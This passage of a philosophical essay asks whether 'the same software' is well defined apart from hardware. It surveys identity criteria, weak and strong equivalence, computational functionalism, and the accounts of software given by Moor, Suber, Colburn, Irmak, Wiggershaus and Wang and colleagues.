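# Is "the same software" well defined apart from the hardware that runs it?

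## What "the same software" can mean

People usually treat a computer program as separate from any one machine. They install the same browser on a laptop and a phone, and when the laptop breaks, they expect to have the same program on its replacement. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists similarly think that a mind depends on the computation a system carries out, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon chips. Both views assume that some fact determines whether two machines run the same program, but that fact is harder to identify than it seems.

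Take a program that computes factorials. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 5 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120. In the programming language C, a programmer might write:

```
int factorial(int n) {
    int result = 1;
    while (n > 1) {
        result = result * n;
        n = n - 1;
    }
    return result;
}
```

Suppose she prepares this program for an Intel laptop and an ARM phone. On each device she enters 5 and gets 120. Whether the two devices have the same software depends on whether she compares their program text, machine code, algorithm, input-output function or running copy.

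### From source code to execution

The lines above are source code, a program as people write it. Processors cannot execute source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions that a processor can execute. The available instructions depend on the instruction set, the list of operations that a family of processors can carry out. Intel's instruction set differs from ARM's, so the compiler has to produce one file for the laptop and another for the phone. The laptop's file will run on a second laptop with the same instruction set, but the phone's processor cannot execute it. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general rule that one source text can yield many machine codes, and one executable file can run on many machines if they share an instruction set.

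When someone starts the program, the processor works through the machine code step by step. A running copy is one execution of a program on a particular machine over a stretch of time. The laptop's run and the phone's run are two events in different places.

There are also layers above the source code. Before she wrote anything, the programmer had a specification, which states what the program must do ("given a whole number, return its factorial") and determines whether the result is correct. She also had an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for meeting the specification. The logician and philosopher Giuseppe Primiero, whose scheme the encyclopedia adopts, distinguishes six layers, which he calls levels of abstraction: the intention to solve some problem, the specification, the algorithm, the source code, the machine code and the execution. Each level allows more than one choice at the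 level below it.

That room for choice also lets quite different texts do the same job. A second programmer might define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and write a procedure that calls itself until it gets down to 1. Given 5, the original loop passes through the products 5, 20, 60 and 120, while the second program goes down to 1 first and then builds up through 2, 6, 24 and 120. A third programmer might store a table of answers instead of multiplying. All three programs compute the same function, in the mathematical sense of a pairing of inputs with outputs, as long as the answers are small enough for the machine to hold.

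| What might be the same | The loop, on the laptop and on the phone | The loop and the self-calling version, both on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Same | Different |
| Machine code | Different | Usually different |
| Algorithm | Same, on the usual view | Disputable |
| Input-output function | Same | Same |
| Running copy | Different | Different |

In ordinary usage, "the same program" can refer to different rows of this table. Someone who says that a phone has "the same program" as a laptop may mean the source text, but that cannot be what they mean if they say that a company rewrote "the same program" in another language. *Why a computer program is a functional whole* (2020) discusses a case like the second, in which a person translates a piece of code line by line from Java into C++, changing the text but keeping all the business logic.

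### Kinds, copies and criteria

Part of the confusion comes from the word "program", which can mean either a kind or a copy of that kind. It is fair to count one program on the two devices or two, just as a shelf with two copies of *Middlemarch* holds one novel or two books. The laptop's file and the phone's file are two things, since deleting one leaves the other where it was. The open question is whether they are copies of one kind. *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* (Angius and Primiero, 2018) draws this distinction by treating identity as a relation that a computational artefact has to itself and copying as a relation between two distinct artefacts.

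Because a running copy lasts for a while, we can also ask whether it stays the same over time. If the laptop goes to sleep halfway through a long calculation and wakes an hour later, is that still the same run? Metaphysicians distinguish sameness at a time (synchronic identity) from sameness across time (diachronic identity). *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains that they try to settle both with identity criteria, which are rules for when x and y are the same thing.

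The German logician Gottlob Frege introduced the idea in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Anyone who uses a sign to stand for an object, he wrote in a passage that Carrara and De Florio (2018), in *Identity Criteria*, quote, needs a criterion "for deciding in all cases whether b is the same as a". He added that we may not always be able to apply it. His example was direction. Nobody can pick up a direction and inspect it, but lines can be drawn and compared, and this gives a way in:

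the direction of line a = the direction of line b, if and only if a is parallel to b.

The rule works because parallelism is an equivalence relation. We count every line as parallel to itself. If a is parallel to b, then b is parallel to a, and if b is also parallel to c, then a is parallel to c. Any relation with these three properties sorts things into classes that never overlap, so each line has exactly one direction.

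Many relations that seem to capture sameness fail this test. Close resemblance fails because each release of a program may closely resemble the one before it, while the fortieth has almost nothing in common with the first. Angius and Primiero describe a similar difficulty, which they take from the philosopher David Wiggins, with identifying any artefact by its functions. An artefact that breaks down gradually can count as the same thing from each day to the next, yet eventually lose too many functions to count as what it was at the start. Copying, in its everyday sense, fails because it goes only one way. When a forger copies a painting, that does not make the painting a copy of the fake.

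Frege's pattern carries over to software easily enough. Let x and y be files, or runs, and let R be some relation between them:

the program of x = the program of y, if and only if R holds between x and y.

The difficulty is choosing R. "Has the same source text as", "has the same machine code as" and "computes the same function as" are all equivalence relations, but each groups files differently. *Sense, reference, and computation* (2020) proposes another candidate for programs in a formal language called type theory: two expressions are the same program if they have exactly the same computational behaviour, so that evaluating one is evaluating the other. By this criterion, renaming a variable doesn't produce a different program, but two programs with the same result are different if one involves more computation.

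Angius and Primiero list further conditions that philosophers have placed on R. It must not hold between all pairs of things, or every program would be the same program. It must not use the identity it is supposed to explain, which rules out "x and y run the same program". It must also be unique, so that each kind of thing has only one relation that fixes identity for its members. If this last condition is right, anyone who finds several good candidates for R has to conclude that "program" names several kinds of thing.

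### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists ran into the same problem when they began to write programs as models of human thinking, because they had to say how much a program must share with a person before it counts as doing what the person does. The standard terms come from Zenon Pylyshyn, and *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) defines them clearly. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. The table of stored factorials is only weakly equivalent to the loop, because it looks up each answer instead of calculating it.

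Dawson uses PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoia, to show how little a match in outputs can establish. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and they did no better than chance at telling them apart. This result is at most evidence of weak equivalence, and only over the conversations that took place, because the psychiatrists saw nothing of how PARRY or the patients arrived at their answers.

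To test for strong equivalence, researchers look at the steps between input and output. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a person to think aloud while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. The person took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon then wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the person's recorded path through the problem. Timing and errors can also be evidence. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes a calculator that takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast. We can explain this difference only by describing the calculator's method. The factorial programs give the same final answers, but a log of their intermediate products distinguishes them, with 5, 20, 60 for one and 2, 6, 24 for the other.

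Dawson's full definition of strong equivalence also requires the two systems to share an architecture. Pylyshyn uses this word for something more abstract than hardware. A functional architecture is the set of basic operations from which an algorithm can be built, whatever physical parts perform them. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, he argues that "every algorithm implicitly presumes some functional architecture", because what counts as a single step depends on what the machine can do in one go. For example, some algorithms need to fetch a stored symbol directly by its name. A Turing machine, the simple device that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, keeps its symbols in a row on a tape and can imitate this operation only by combining others. Pylyshyn would then say that the imitated architecture executes the algorithm and the Turing machine does not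 execute it directly.

The laptop and the phone go through the same steps if the basic operations are those of C (multiply, subtract, compare), but they may go through different steps if the basic operations are those of each processor's own instruction set. So "the same algorithm" depends on a machine of some sort, though that machine may exist only as a description of what it can do.

There is also no agreed definition of an algorithm that we could use instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the logician Yiannis Moschovakis objects to equating algorithms with abstract machines. Many different abstract machines carry out mergesort, a common way of sorting a list, and it is unclear which of them would be mergesort itself. He proposes that the algorithm is a system of equations, which all the machines implement.

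Weak equivalence ignores everything inside the system, but it still requires a decision about what counts as the same output. The philosopher Mark Sprevak imagines two programs for addition, one that uses Arabic numerals and one that uses Roman numerals. Their outputs "7" and "VII" are different strings of symbols, and they count as the same output only to someone who reads both as numbers. Gualtiero Piccinini, by contrast, holds that the symbols and the operations on them are enough to identify a program, regardless of what the symbols stand for.

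### Why consciousness needs an answer

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Consciousness here means experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee. David Chalmers defends the related claim that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind, as Egan summarises it in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*.

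People often summarize the view as "same computation, same consciousness", which means nothing until someone defines "same computation". A program could reproduce everything a human brain does, and a vast table could store that program's answer to every possible input. If "same computation" means the same input-output function, functionalists must treat the program and the table alike, but if it means the same algorithm, they can say that one is conscious and the other is not.

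Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, acknowledge that "computational organization", a phrase in their definition of the view, has no precise definition. They find both readings in the literature, tracing the input-output reading to Turing, who proposed testing intelligence by conversation alone, and the algorithmic reading to Chalmers, Piccinini and others. In their example, bubble sort and merge sort turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list by different methods, and a functionalist might well think that consciousness is sensitive to the method. Bubble sort on a Mac and bubble sort on a Lenovo seem to be the same method on two machines, but they write that even in this case people dispute what makes two physical processes carry out the same method.

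Three questions are easy to confuse. Is software a different kind of thing from hardware? When are two programs the same? And does everything that runs the same program have the same conscious experience, if it has any?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Philosophers have attacked the division between software and hardware since the late 1970s, as Angius and Symons recount in *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science*. But someone who thinks a program is only a physical pattern still has to say when two patterns are the same program. Conversely, a rule might specify when two files carry the same program and leave open what sort of thing a program is. Timothy Williamson draws a similar distinction in *Fregean directions*, where he observes that specifying when two lines have the same direction, as Frege's rule does, is different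 from specifying when two directions are identical.

Even a perfect criterion for when two programs are the same would not settle whether a digital machine could be conscious. Campero and colleagues point out that someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that any digital machine could be conscious, because they think the right computation is analog. Someone can also reject computational functionalism but allow that digital machines could be conscious if their hardware meets certain non-computational conditions.

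## The view that software and hardware are not two kinds of thing

Anyone who says that two machines run the same software on different hardware assumes that a machine divides into software and hardware. In 1978 the philosopher James Moor called this division one of three myths of computer science. He accepted that it helps people who work with computers but denied that it separates two kinds of thing. Ten years later the philosopher Peter Suber went further and concluded that hardware is a kind of software.

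### Moor's argument

Moor starts by noting that we can describe a program in two ways. The factorial program on the laptop's disk is a list of instructions, and it is also a physical pattern in the disk's material. We can also describe the laptop in these two ways, as a device that calculates or as an arrangement of metal and silicon. Rapaport, in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, compares this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When a chess computer makes a bad move, one person may blame a defective transistor and another a faulty line of the program, but both are explaining the same machine's behavior. Since both kinds of description apply to programs and to computers, the difference between software and hardware cannot be the difference between symbols and physical states.

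Moor also held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that no program exists without some physical form, even if that form is only ink on paper. This does not prove that a program is a physical thing, since something can depend on a physical object without being that object, as a dent depends on a surface. A program also seems to survive when its owner copies it to a new disk and throws the old one away. Moor's premise counts against the view that software is a separate, purely abstract part of a working computer, because anything one can point to inside the machine will be physical.

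Moor defines a program as "a set of instructions which a computer can follow" to perform an activity (quoted in Rapaport), to avoid placing programs on either side of the division between software and hardware from the start. He also counts instructions that the computer cannot follow yet, if people acknowledge an effective procedure (a mechanical, step-by-step method) for putting them into a form that it can follow. Compiling is such a procedure, so the C text of the factorial program is a program for both the laptop and the phone. The laptop's machine code is a program for the phone only if someone has a procedure for translating Intel's instructions into ARM's.

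Moor then defines software for a given person and a given computer system. It consists of "those programs which can be run on the computer system", with the further condition that they "contain instructions the person can change". The hardware is "that part of the computer system which is not software". Written out in the style of the earlier criteria:

Something is software for a given person and computer if and only if it is a program for that computer and the person can change its instructions.

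Rapaport points out that being software is then a relation between three things, so one item can be software for one person and hardware for another. His example is a Java program, which is software for the programmer who wrote it but hardware for a user who doesn't know Java or has no access to the file.

Buda and Primiero call the distinction between hardware and software "notoriously weak" because people ran programs on early computers by working levers, buttons and wires. By Moor's definition, the wiring of such a machine was software for a technician who could change it, even though it was a physical part of the computer, and hardware for a clerk who only fed in the numbers. The field-programmable gate array is a modern counterpart. An engineer can change this chip's internal connections by loading a file, much as a programmer changes code, but the owner of the finished device cannot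 change them.

What counts as software depends on the task as well as the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Moor, software developers may count algorithms and source code as software, and machine code and processors as hardware. Engineers who build circuits to carry out a fixed program may call many of the physical parts software. Rapaport recounts a dispute over Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code for several ciphers. The US State Department let people export the book, on the ground that it was already public, but treated a floppy disk with the same code as a munition and refused permission to export it.

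Moor's definition has some odd results. If the user in Rapaport's example spends the summer learning Java, and has access to the file, a piece of her computer's hardware becomes software without changing. The definition also leaves unclear what counts as being able to change something. Most people could alter a circuit with a soldering iron and enough patience, so the definition needs some limit on effort. Moor thinks that the distinction only reflects what people do with computers, so these results are less serious objections than they would be if he were trying to find two kinds of thing in the machine. But they do suggest that ease of change is a poor guide to what people usually mean by "software", since a user who cannot edit her browser still thinks of it as software.

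### Suber's argument that hardware is software

Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, begins with the ordinary idea that software is a pattern that a machine can read and execute. By "pattern" he means any definite structure, whether or not it has any regularity. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine can read a pattern if the pattern has a suitable physical form, such as magnetised spots on a disk or holes in a card, and fits the grammar of the machine's language.
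2. Any pattern can take a physical form, because anything that people can conceive clearly enough to call a pattern, they can draw or describe in some notation. Suber calls this the Sensible Principle.
3. People can copy any continuous pattern, such as a photograph, into separate symbols as accurately as they like. He calls this the Digital Principle.
4. For any finite pattern, someone could devise a language and a machine that would make it a program that does something interesting. He calls this the Noiseless Principle, since no pattern is noise to every possible machine.
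5. So any pattern is readable and executable, and is therefore software.
6. Every physical object has some pattern, and this includes computers. So hardware is software.

Suber accepts that his view makes everything software, including the trees in the Yukon, the papers on his desk and a dirty ashtray. "Hardware, in short, is also software," he writes, "but only because everything is." He says that he has given some argument for his principles but has not proved them.

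In this argument, software only has to be "readable" and "executable", so a pattern can count as software when it isn't running. A word processor, for example, is still software when its disk is in a drawer. A pattern doesn't have to be ready to run either. A program jotted on the back of an envelope is software, as is source code that hasn't been compiled, and so would be a program that needs more memory than any existing computer has. Each of these patterns would run if certain conditions were met, and Suber thinks that the ashtray differs from them only in how many conditions it needs.

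Suber also makes a more modest argument. Engineers build some programs, usually called firmware, into a computer's circuits. Someone could copy the pattern in such a circuit onto a disk or punched cards, and Suber calls this property of software "liftability". Firmware also makes other programs possible, because it provides the language in which the machine reads them. He therefore describes firmware as hardware that is software. This argument is convincing without any claim about ashtrays, but it shows only that some hardware is software. To show that all hardware is software, Suber needs the claim that every pattern is a program for some possible machine.

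### From "could be read" to "is a program"

A pattern isn't already a program just because someone could build a machine to run it. A locksmith could build a lock to fit any pebble, but that doesn't make every pebble a key. Moor's definition avoids this mistake because it ties a program to a particular computer and requires an acknowledged procedure for turning the program into instructions that computer can follow. Compilers do this for C, but nobody has a procedure for turning an ashtray into instructions for a laptop. Suber replies that the difference is one of degree, but many small differences can add up to a large one, as they can between the first and fortieth releases of a program.

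The pattern alone also probably doesn't determine which program it counts as. Suppose an engineer wants a heap of gravel to count as the factorial program. She scans the heap and builds a reader that loads the factorial file whenever it detects exactly this arrangement of stones. The gravel now seems to pass Suber's test. His only restriction on what counts as interesting is that the program must not do the same thing for every input, and the factorial program meets it. But the engineer had to put the whole factorial program into the reader. If she had put a sorting program there, the same gravel would have counted as a sorting program.

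Suber would say that this is true of all software, because "software patterns do not carry their own meanings" and need a machine to interpret them. An ordinary file still differs from the gravel, because Intel's engineers decided how their processors would respond to each instruction before anyone wrote the factorial program, and the same rules apply to millions of other files. If the programmer replaces the multiplication with an addition, the laptop's behaviour changes as those rules predict, whereas moving one stone would only stop the reader from recognising the heap.

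Requiring software to be executable doesn't exclude the gravel either, because Suber counts almost anything as execution. If a random file crashes the computer at once, he counts the crash as an execution, since the file has affected the machine. He concedes that any non-arbitrary distinction between a good run and a crash depends on a purpose, such as what the programmer wanted. Rapaport raises a related doubt by asking what it would mean to execute a text that contains no instructions, such as a chapter of his book.

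Suber offers a weaker version of his conclusion. He would not object if someone refused to call a pattern "software" until a suitable language and machine existed, as long as they admitted that both could in principle be developed. In this version, hardware could always serve as software, but the two can still differ in how people actually use them.

### Two attempts to keep the distinction

Duncan (2017) separates software from hardware by their roles. He defines a software program as a specification, made up of instructions in a programming language, that a physical object carries in machine-readable form. He defines hardware as an artifact whose functions produce the result of a calculation. Duncan builds on Raymond Turner's idea that a specification sets the standard for whether something is correct.

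Suppose the laptop returns 119 when someone enters 5. If the source code is wrong, the program has a bug, because it departs from its specification. If the code is right but a damaged processor multiplies wrongly, the laptop malfunctions, because it departs from the program. The user sees the same wrong answer either way, but the programmer would correct the code in the first case and replace the processor in the second. This difference does not depend on who can edit the code. It also gives a reason to exclude the ashtray, since no machine would be malfunctioning if it failed to run an ashtray as a program.

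Duncan can accept that firmware seems to fall on both sides, because his account distinguishes the instructions from the chip that carries them. Machines with fixed wiring are harder for him to explain. Rapaport describes a machine that can only add two numbers. Nobody has written down its program, which consists of the way the parts fit together. Since the machine has no instructions in a programming language, Duncan would apparently have to say that it has no software, while a phone that adds the same numbers with a calculator app does. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means a machine can do what a program does without having a program.

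Roles can also depend on which description someone takes as the standard. Suppose a processor multiplies by looking up entries in a table etched into its circuits, and one entry is wrong. When the processor uses that entry, it follows its table but gives a wrong product. It is working by the standard of the table but faulty by that of the published instruction set, so an engineer has to choose which description it was supposed to satisfy before saying whether it works.

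Abbott (2019), in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, proposes a border between hardware and software that doesn't depend on each person's abilities. It consists of four abstractions that engineers build physically: the bit, sequentiality (one step comes after another), state (the condition the machine is in) and transition (the change from one state to the next). A bit has two possible values, usually written as 0 and 1. A circuit contains voltages, and engineers design it so that programmers can treat these voltages as two values. Abbott therefore describes the bit as a hardware implementation of an abstract data type, which is a kind of item defined by the operations people can perform on it.

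By this standard, firmware that consists of stored bits is software, whether or not the owner can change it. The Java program's classification also doesn't change when she learns Java. The fixed wiring of an adding machine is hardware, because it handles bits but isn't made of them.

People still help determine where this border lies. Abbott compares a computer with a light switch. He argues that, strictly speaking, the switch does not turn a light on or off, because "on" and "off" are abstractions, which exist only in minds. We build the switch so that flipping it changes the world in a way we understand as the light being on. Similarly, we build computers so that we can understand what they do as manipulating symbols. Abbott's border is more stable than Moor's because a whole community of engineers and programmers shares it, but it comes from how that community designs and understands its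 machines.

### Sameness relative to a boundary

If Moor is right, "the same software on different hardware" has no definite meaning until someone says where the software ends. A programmer who works in C and leaves the rest to the compiler may treat the source code as software and everything below it as hardware. For her, the laptop and the phone in the earlier example have the same software. A colleague who edits machine code by hand draws the line lower, and for him the devices have different software, because the two machine-code files contain different instructions. The two programmers agree on every fact about the devices, and they would contradict each other only if there were one correct place for the line.

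This makes the phrase relative, but not ill defined. "The lamp is on the left" is also incomplete until we know where the speaker is standing, and then it is true or false. "The same software" needs Frege's relation R as well as a boundary, because the boundary settles only which parts of the two machines to compare, and R says when those parts match. For example, the C programmer's boundary does not settle whether the loop and the self-calling version of the factorial program are the same software.

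Suber runs into this problem when he asks when two patterns are the same program. If software is pattern, then changing a single bit should produce a different program. Sometimes that is the right result, for instance when the change in effect inserts a "not". But people also speak of the same program after someone has translated it, adapted it to another computer or deleted its comments. Suber thinks that in these cases they are referring to two products designed for the same purpose. He leaves open whether purpose is something beyond pattern or somehow arises from it.

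If programs are identified by their purpose, the laptop's file and the phone's file are the same program. The loop, the self-calling version and the table of stored answers are also the same program if their only purpose is to provide factorials. Identifying programs by purpose is therefore close to weak equivalence. Identifying them by exact pattern is so strict that removing a comment from the source code would produce a new program.

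"The same software" is harder to define if all hardware is software. The laptop's software would then include the pattern of scratches on its case, so no two laptops would have the same software. To avoid this, someone has to decide which part of the laptop's physical pattern matters, which again draws a boundary between software and hardware.

The boundary's dependence on people does no harm to someone who sells or repairs computers, but it is a problem for a computational functionalist who says that the same software would bring the same experience. Whether a system feels pain presumably does not depend on what a technician can edit, so Moor's boundary is wrong for the functionalist's purpose. Abbott's border is no easier to apply to a brain, since no engineer built bits into it. Suber suggests that neural patterns are software if someone could transfer them from the brain to silicon, but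 adds that whether intelligence would move with them depends on whether the mind is reducible to the brain. The functionalist therefore has to find a boundary in the system itself, or drop the word "software" and say which features of a system's organisation she means.

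## The view that software is an abstract thing people make

Moor denied that software and hardware are two kinds of thing. Several later philosophers have argued that software is a distinct kind of thing, one that people make but that has no location. Philosophers call things without a location abstract, like the number 7, and things with a location concrete, like a brass 7 on a front door. Software is hard to classify this way because a programmer can print, email or delete it, yet none of the discs and files she handles seems to be the software itself.

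### Colburn's concrete abstraction

Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, calls software a "concrete abstraction", meaning that it is both abstract and concrete. He distinguishes its medium of description, which is text in a formal language, from its medium of execution, which is circuits and semiconductors. For example, a compiler can turn the line c = a + b into three simpler instructions: copy a into a small store inside the processor, add b, and copy the result to c. Another tool then turns these into rows of ones and zeros. For Colburn, even the ones and zeros belong to the medium of description, because the machine contains only physical states that people have agreed to read as digits. Programmers once set these states by hand, flipping a switch up or down for each digit. Tools now do this, so the step from text to circuits is easy to overlook.

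Colburn also thinks that programmers abstract differently from mathematicians, who do it by removing content. In one of his examples, someone writes down axioms for plane geometry, replaces "point", "line" and "plane" with bare symbols, and can still prove theorems, though they are no longer about space in particular. Programmers abstract in order to talk about more things, which Colburn calls enlarging content. Multiplying two tables of numbers takes several nested loops, but once a programmer has named those loops MultiplyMatrices, she can write a single line and ignore the order in which they fill the table. She can also define a customer or a flight plan as a type of data with its own operations, although the processor handles only binary numbers. The geometry permanently loses the meaning of "point", but a compiler has to restore the detail the programmer left out before the program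 can run.

Colburn calls software a "concrete abstraction" because a program in a computer's memory is concrete, consisting of physical states, while its description in text is abstract. An abstract thing cannot push charges around a circuit, so he needs another reason why the two match so well. He borrows one from an old theory of mind and body, in which God sets mental and physical events running in step without either causing the other. In Colburn's version, the people who design processors and compilers, and the programmer who uses them, set up the match.

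Irmak, in *Software is an abstract artifact*, objects that nothing can be both concrete and abstract. If being concrete means having a place in space and time, and being abstract means lacking one, then a "concrete abstraction" would have contradictory essential properties. Irmak is replying to Colburn's 2000 book, which he says never explains the phrase. The explanation in the 1999 article avoids the contradiction by treating the program as concrete and only its description as abstract. But it is unclear whether people use "software" to mean the program or the description. If they mean the concrete program, then the laptop and the phone in the factorial example hold two programs that share a description in C.

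### What software is not

Irmak thinks that a theory of software should fit what programmers and users already believe, so he tests each candidate against how people ordinarily talk. Software cannot be an execution, because switching off the computer ends an execution of Windows 7 without destroying Windows 7. It cannot be a copy, because snapping a Windows 7 disc in half destroys only the disc. It cannot be the text, because Firefox 3 had different texts for Windows and the Mac, yet people counted it as one browser.

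That leaves the algorithm, which Irmak takes to be an eternal mathematical object. He gives two main reasons why software is something else. In the first, a programmer at a large company and a computer science student independently come up with the same algorithm at the same moment. Millions of people install the company's program, which becomes expensive and fashionable, while the student's stays on his own computer. Irmak concludes that there are two programs with one algorithm, so software must have the same origin to be the same software. This argument is not very strong, because if there were only one program, it would be popular and the student would own an unusual copy of it, much as one novel can be expensive in one shop and free in another.

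Updates give Irmak a better reason to deny that software is its algorithm. Windows 7 installed updates almost every day, and Irmak says that each one changed its algorithm, yet users still had Windows 7. He uses the way developers number releases to answer the objection that every update produces a new program. Under one common scheme, a release has three numbers, for major changes, minor changes and small repairs. Firefox 6.0.2, for example, was a repair of Firefox 6.0.1 that fixed two bugs. If software were its algorithm, the two releases would be different pieces of software, and hardly anyone who makes or uses browsers would agree.

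Irmak also cites a 1990 case in which a federal court in Boston held that a spreadsheet program called VP-Planner infringed the copyright in the user interface of a rival, Lotus 1-2-3. He infers that the identity of software depends partly on how it looks and feels to users. But the court only had to find that VP-Planner copied something the law protects, and the two could still be different software, just as a novelist who copies a chapter from another book infringes its copyright but still writes a different novel.

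### How software begins and ends

Irmak models his view of software on musical works. Software is not its text, its executions or its copies, just as a symphony is not its score, its performances or any copy of the score. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that a symphony is not merely a pattern of sounds either, because such patterns are eternal, while composers create their works. He proposed that Beethoven's Seventh Symphony is a pattern of sounds as indicated by Beethoven in 1811–12, where "indicating" a pattern roughly means picking it out in composing. By analogy, Windows 7 would be an algorithm as indicated by its engineers in 2009.

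Irmak finds this nearly right, but he thinks it leaves no room for software to change. On this view, if the engineers revise the algorithm, they indicate a different one and so make a different program. Levinson might say that they had indicated a vague pattern that covers both the old algorithm and the new one. Irmak replies that they then never revised anything, because the vague pattern was there all along.

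His own proposal is that software is an abstract artifact, which exists in time but has no location in space. It begins when one or more authors, intending to make software, come up with an algorithm and write it down. It lasts until its authors no longer exist, every copy is gone, nobody will ever run it again and nobody remembers it.

Irmak's example is NIM, a game that the British company Ferranti presented in 1951 on a computer built only to play it. If every copy were destroyed, including the replica of the machine in a Berlin museum, and everyone forgot the game, even the engineers who made it, then according to Irmak NIM would cease to exist. He seems to drop one of his own conditions here, since engineers who forgot the game would still be its living authors. If a stranger later came up with the same algorithm and called the result NIM, she would have made a new program.

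Irmak says less about when two pieces of software are the same. They must share an origin, and software can survive changes to its text and algorithm, but he does not say how many. He has no doubt that Firefox 6.0.1 and 6.0.2 are the same software, but he allows that someone might hesitate over 2.2.2 and 6.0.2. A chain of small changes connects those two versions, and if each change preserves identity, so does the whole chain. Irmak could accept this and dismiss the hesitation, or he could say that one of the changes was too large, but he offers no rule for finding it. At the end of the paper, he leaves the identity conditions of software for another occasion.

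A shared origin and an unbroken history would not be enough to make two programs the same software. Suppose two teams each take a copy of the factorial program, and over ten years one team turns it into a statistics package and the other into a card game. Both products came from the same program through a series of small changes, but nobody would call them the same software.

### How anyone can make an abstract thing

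Irmak's view also runs into a puzzle that philosophers of art call the problem of creation. Wiggershaus (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applies it to programs. He considers three claims:

1. Programs are abstract.
2. People create programs.
3. Nobody can create an abstract thing.

Three claims are each plausible but cannot all be true: programs are abstract, people create them, and abstract things cannot be created. Programs seem abstract because one program can have many copies and survive the loss of any of them. People clearly do create programs, since many write them for a living. And to create something is usually to cause it to exist, whereas philosophers generally hold that abstract things neither cause anything nor have causes.

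Platonists deny that people create programs. They think that programs, like numbers on many accounts, exist outside space and time, and that programmers discover them. Wiggershaus finds this view in the work of Selmer Bringsjord and Begley. Bringsjord doubts that computer science has any artifacts, because he thinks its core elements belong to logic. Begley compares algorithms to novels and speeches and takes all of them to be abstract types. Platonists have to explain how people can learn about things that have no effects on them. They also have to describe programming as a kind of exploration, in which a programmer who introduces a bug has found a different program from the one she was looking for.

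Platonism does give a fairly definite answer about when programs are the same. If a program is an eternal structure, then two people who find the same structure have found the same program, whatever their histories. The company's programmer and the student would therefore have the same program. But an update could not change this program, because nothing can change an eternal structure. It could only replace one program with another, which is the result Irmak wanted to avoid.

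Nominalists deny that abstract programs exist. Some deny that programs exist at all and treat talk about them as a convenient way of talking about something else. Others identify programs with concrete things. Wiggershaus cites Marcus Rossberg, who proposes that a program is an equivalence class of inscriptions, meaning all the physical marks, on hard drives, memory cards and so on, that count as equivalent. As Wiggershaus notes, nobody has said how to recognise the members of such a class, or how to exclude the electrical states of a toaster. Saying which inscriptions are equivalent means choosing Frege's relation R, so Rossberg's proposal presupposes a test of sameness and cannot supply one.

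Creationists, including Irmak, hold that people can create abstract things. They can point to constitutions and fictional characters, which have no location and which people seem to have created. The philosopher Amie Thomasson developed the fullest theory of this sort, first for fictional characters. On her account, such abstract things depend on concrete ones, such as an author's acts and the surviving copies. Irmak later used this idea to explain how an author can create an abstract thing without causally interacting with it. The author only moves ink or presses keys, and the abstract thing comes to exist because what it depends on now exists. The drawback is that this view adds a category of things that are neither concrete nor eternal.

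Wiggershaus is sympathetic to creationism, mainly because it fits how programmers work, but he doesn't conclude that it is better than the rival views. He thinks the choice depends on general questions about causation and abstract objects, which studying computers won't settle.

### One word for several things

Wiggershaus's own answer to the larger question is that "program" is a polyseme, a word with several related senses. "Rock" is different, because its senses of stone and music are unrelated and only share a spelling. He gives this example: "That program is well written/beautifully coded. It runs fast." The first sentence describes a text and the second a physical process, although "it" is supposed to refer to the same program. The word also covers mathematical objects, and it once covered wiring. Scientists programmed ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, by connecting its units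 with cables, and they recorded their programs as wiring diagrams.

If he is right, Colburn was describing two things that share a name, and nothing has to be both concrete and abstract. The interesting question is then how the two are connected. Wiggershaus thinks that people connect them by using machines to carry out computations. This is a claim about implementation, and it belongs with the question of what a machine's physics can determine.

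"The same program" is therefore ambiguous too. Wiggershaus discusses two IBM computers from around 1960, the 709, which used vacuum tubes, and the 7090, which used transistors. They had the same logical layout and could run the same source code. Someone who uses "program" for a text will say that both machines ran one program, while someone who uses it for a particular configuration of machine parts may say that there were two. These answers are compatible because they use "program" in different senses.

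Even after the senses are distinguished, each still needs its own criterion of sameness. Wiggershaus deliberately does not give these criteria, because he thinks one can say what category programs belong to without them.

### A word processor after thirty years

Wang, Guarino and colleagues take up the question that Irmak left open in *Software as a Social Artifact*. Their main example is Microsoft Word, which first appeared in 1983. Over the next thirty years its developers rewrote the code and changed the program's features, but people still regarded it as the same product. If software were just code, they point out, Word in 2013 would be different software from Word in 1983.

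They explain this with a series of artifacts, each of which constitutes the next. Philosophers often illustrate constitution with a statue and its clay. The clay makes up the statue but is not identical to it, because the clay can survive when someone squashes the statue. Similarly, code comes to constitute a program when somebody intends it to do a certain job in a certain way. If a programmer accidentally deletes a line, what remains may still be valid code, but the program is now faulty.

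Their example is a program that links all the points in a network using the least total length of connections. Two well-known algorithms do this. Prim's builds one connected network outwards from a starting point, while Kruskal's adds the shortest links first, wherever they are, and skips any that would close a loop. A company might use either one to connect its routers with as little cable as possible.

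| Artifact | What has to stay the same | A change it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact sequence of instructions | None |
| Program | The algorithm its makers intend | New variable names, or a new programming language |
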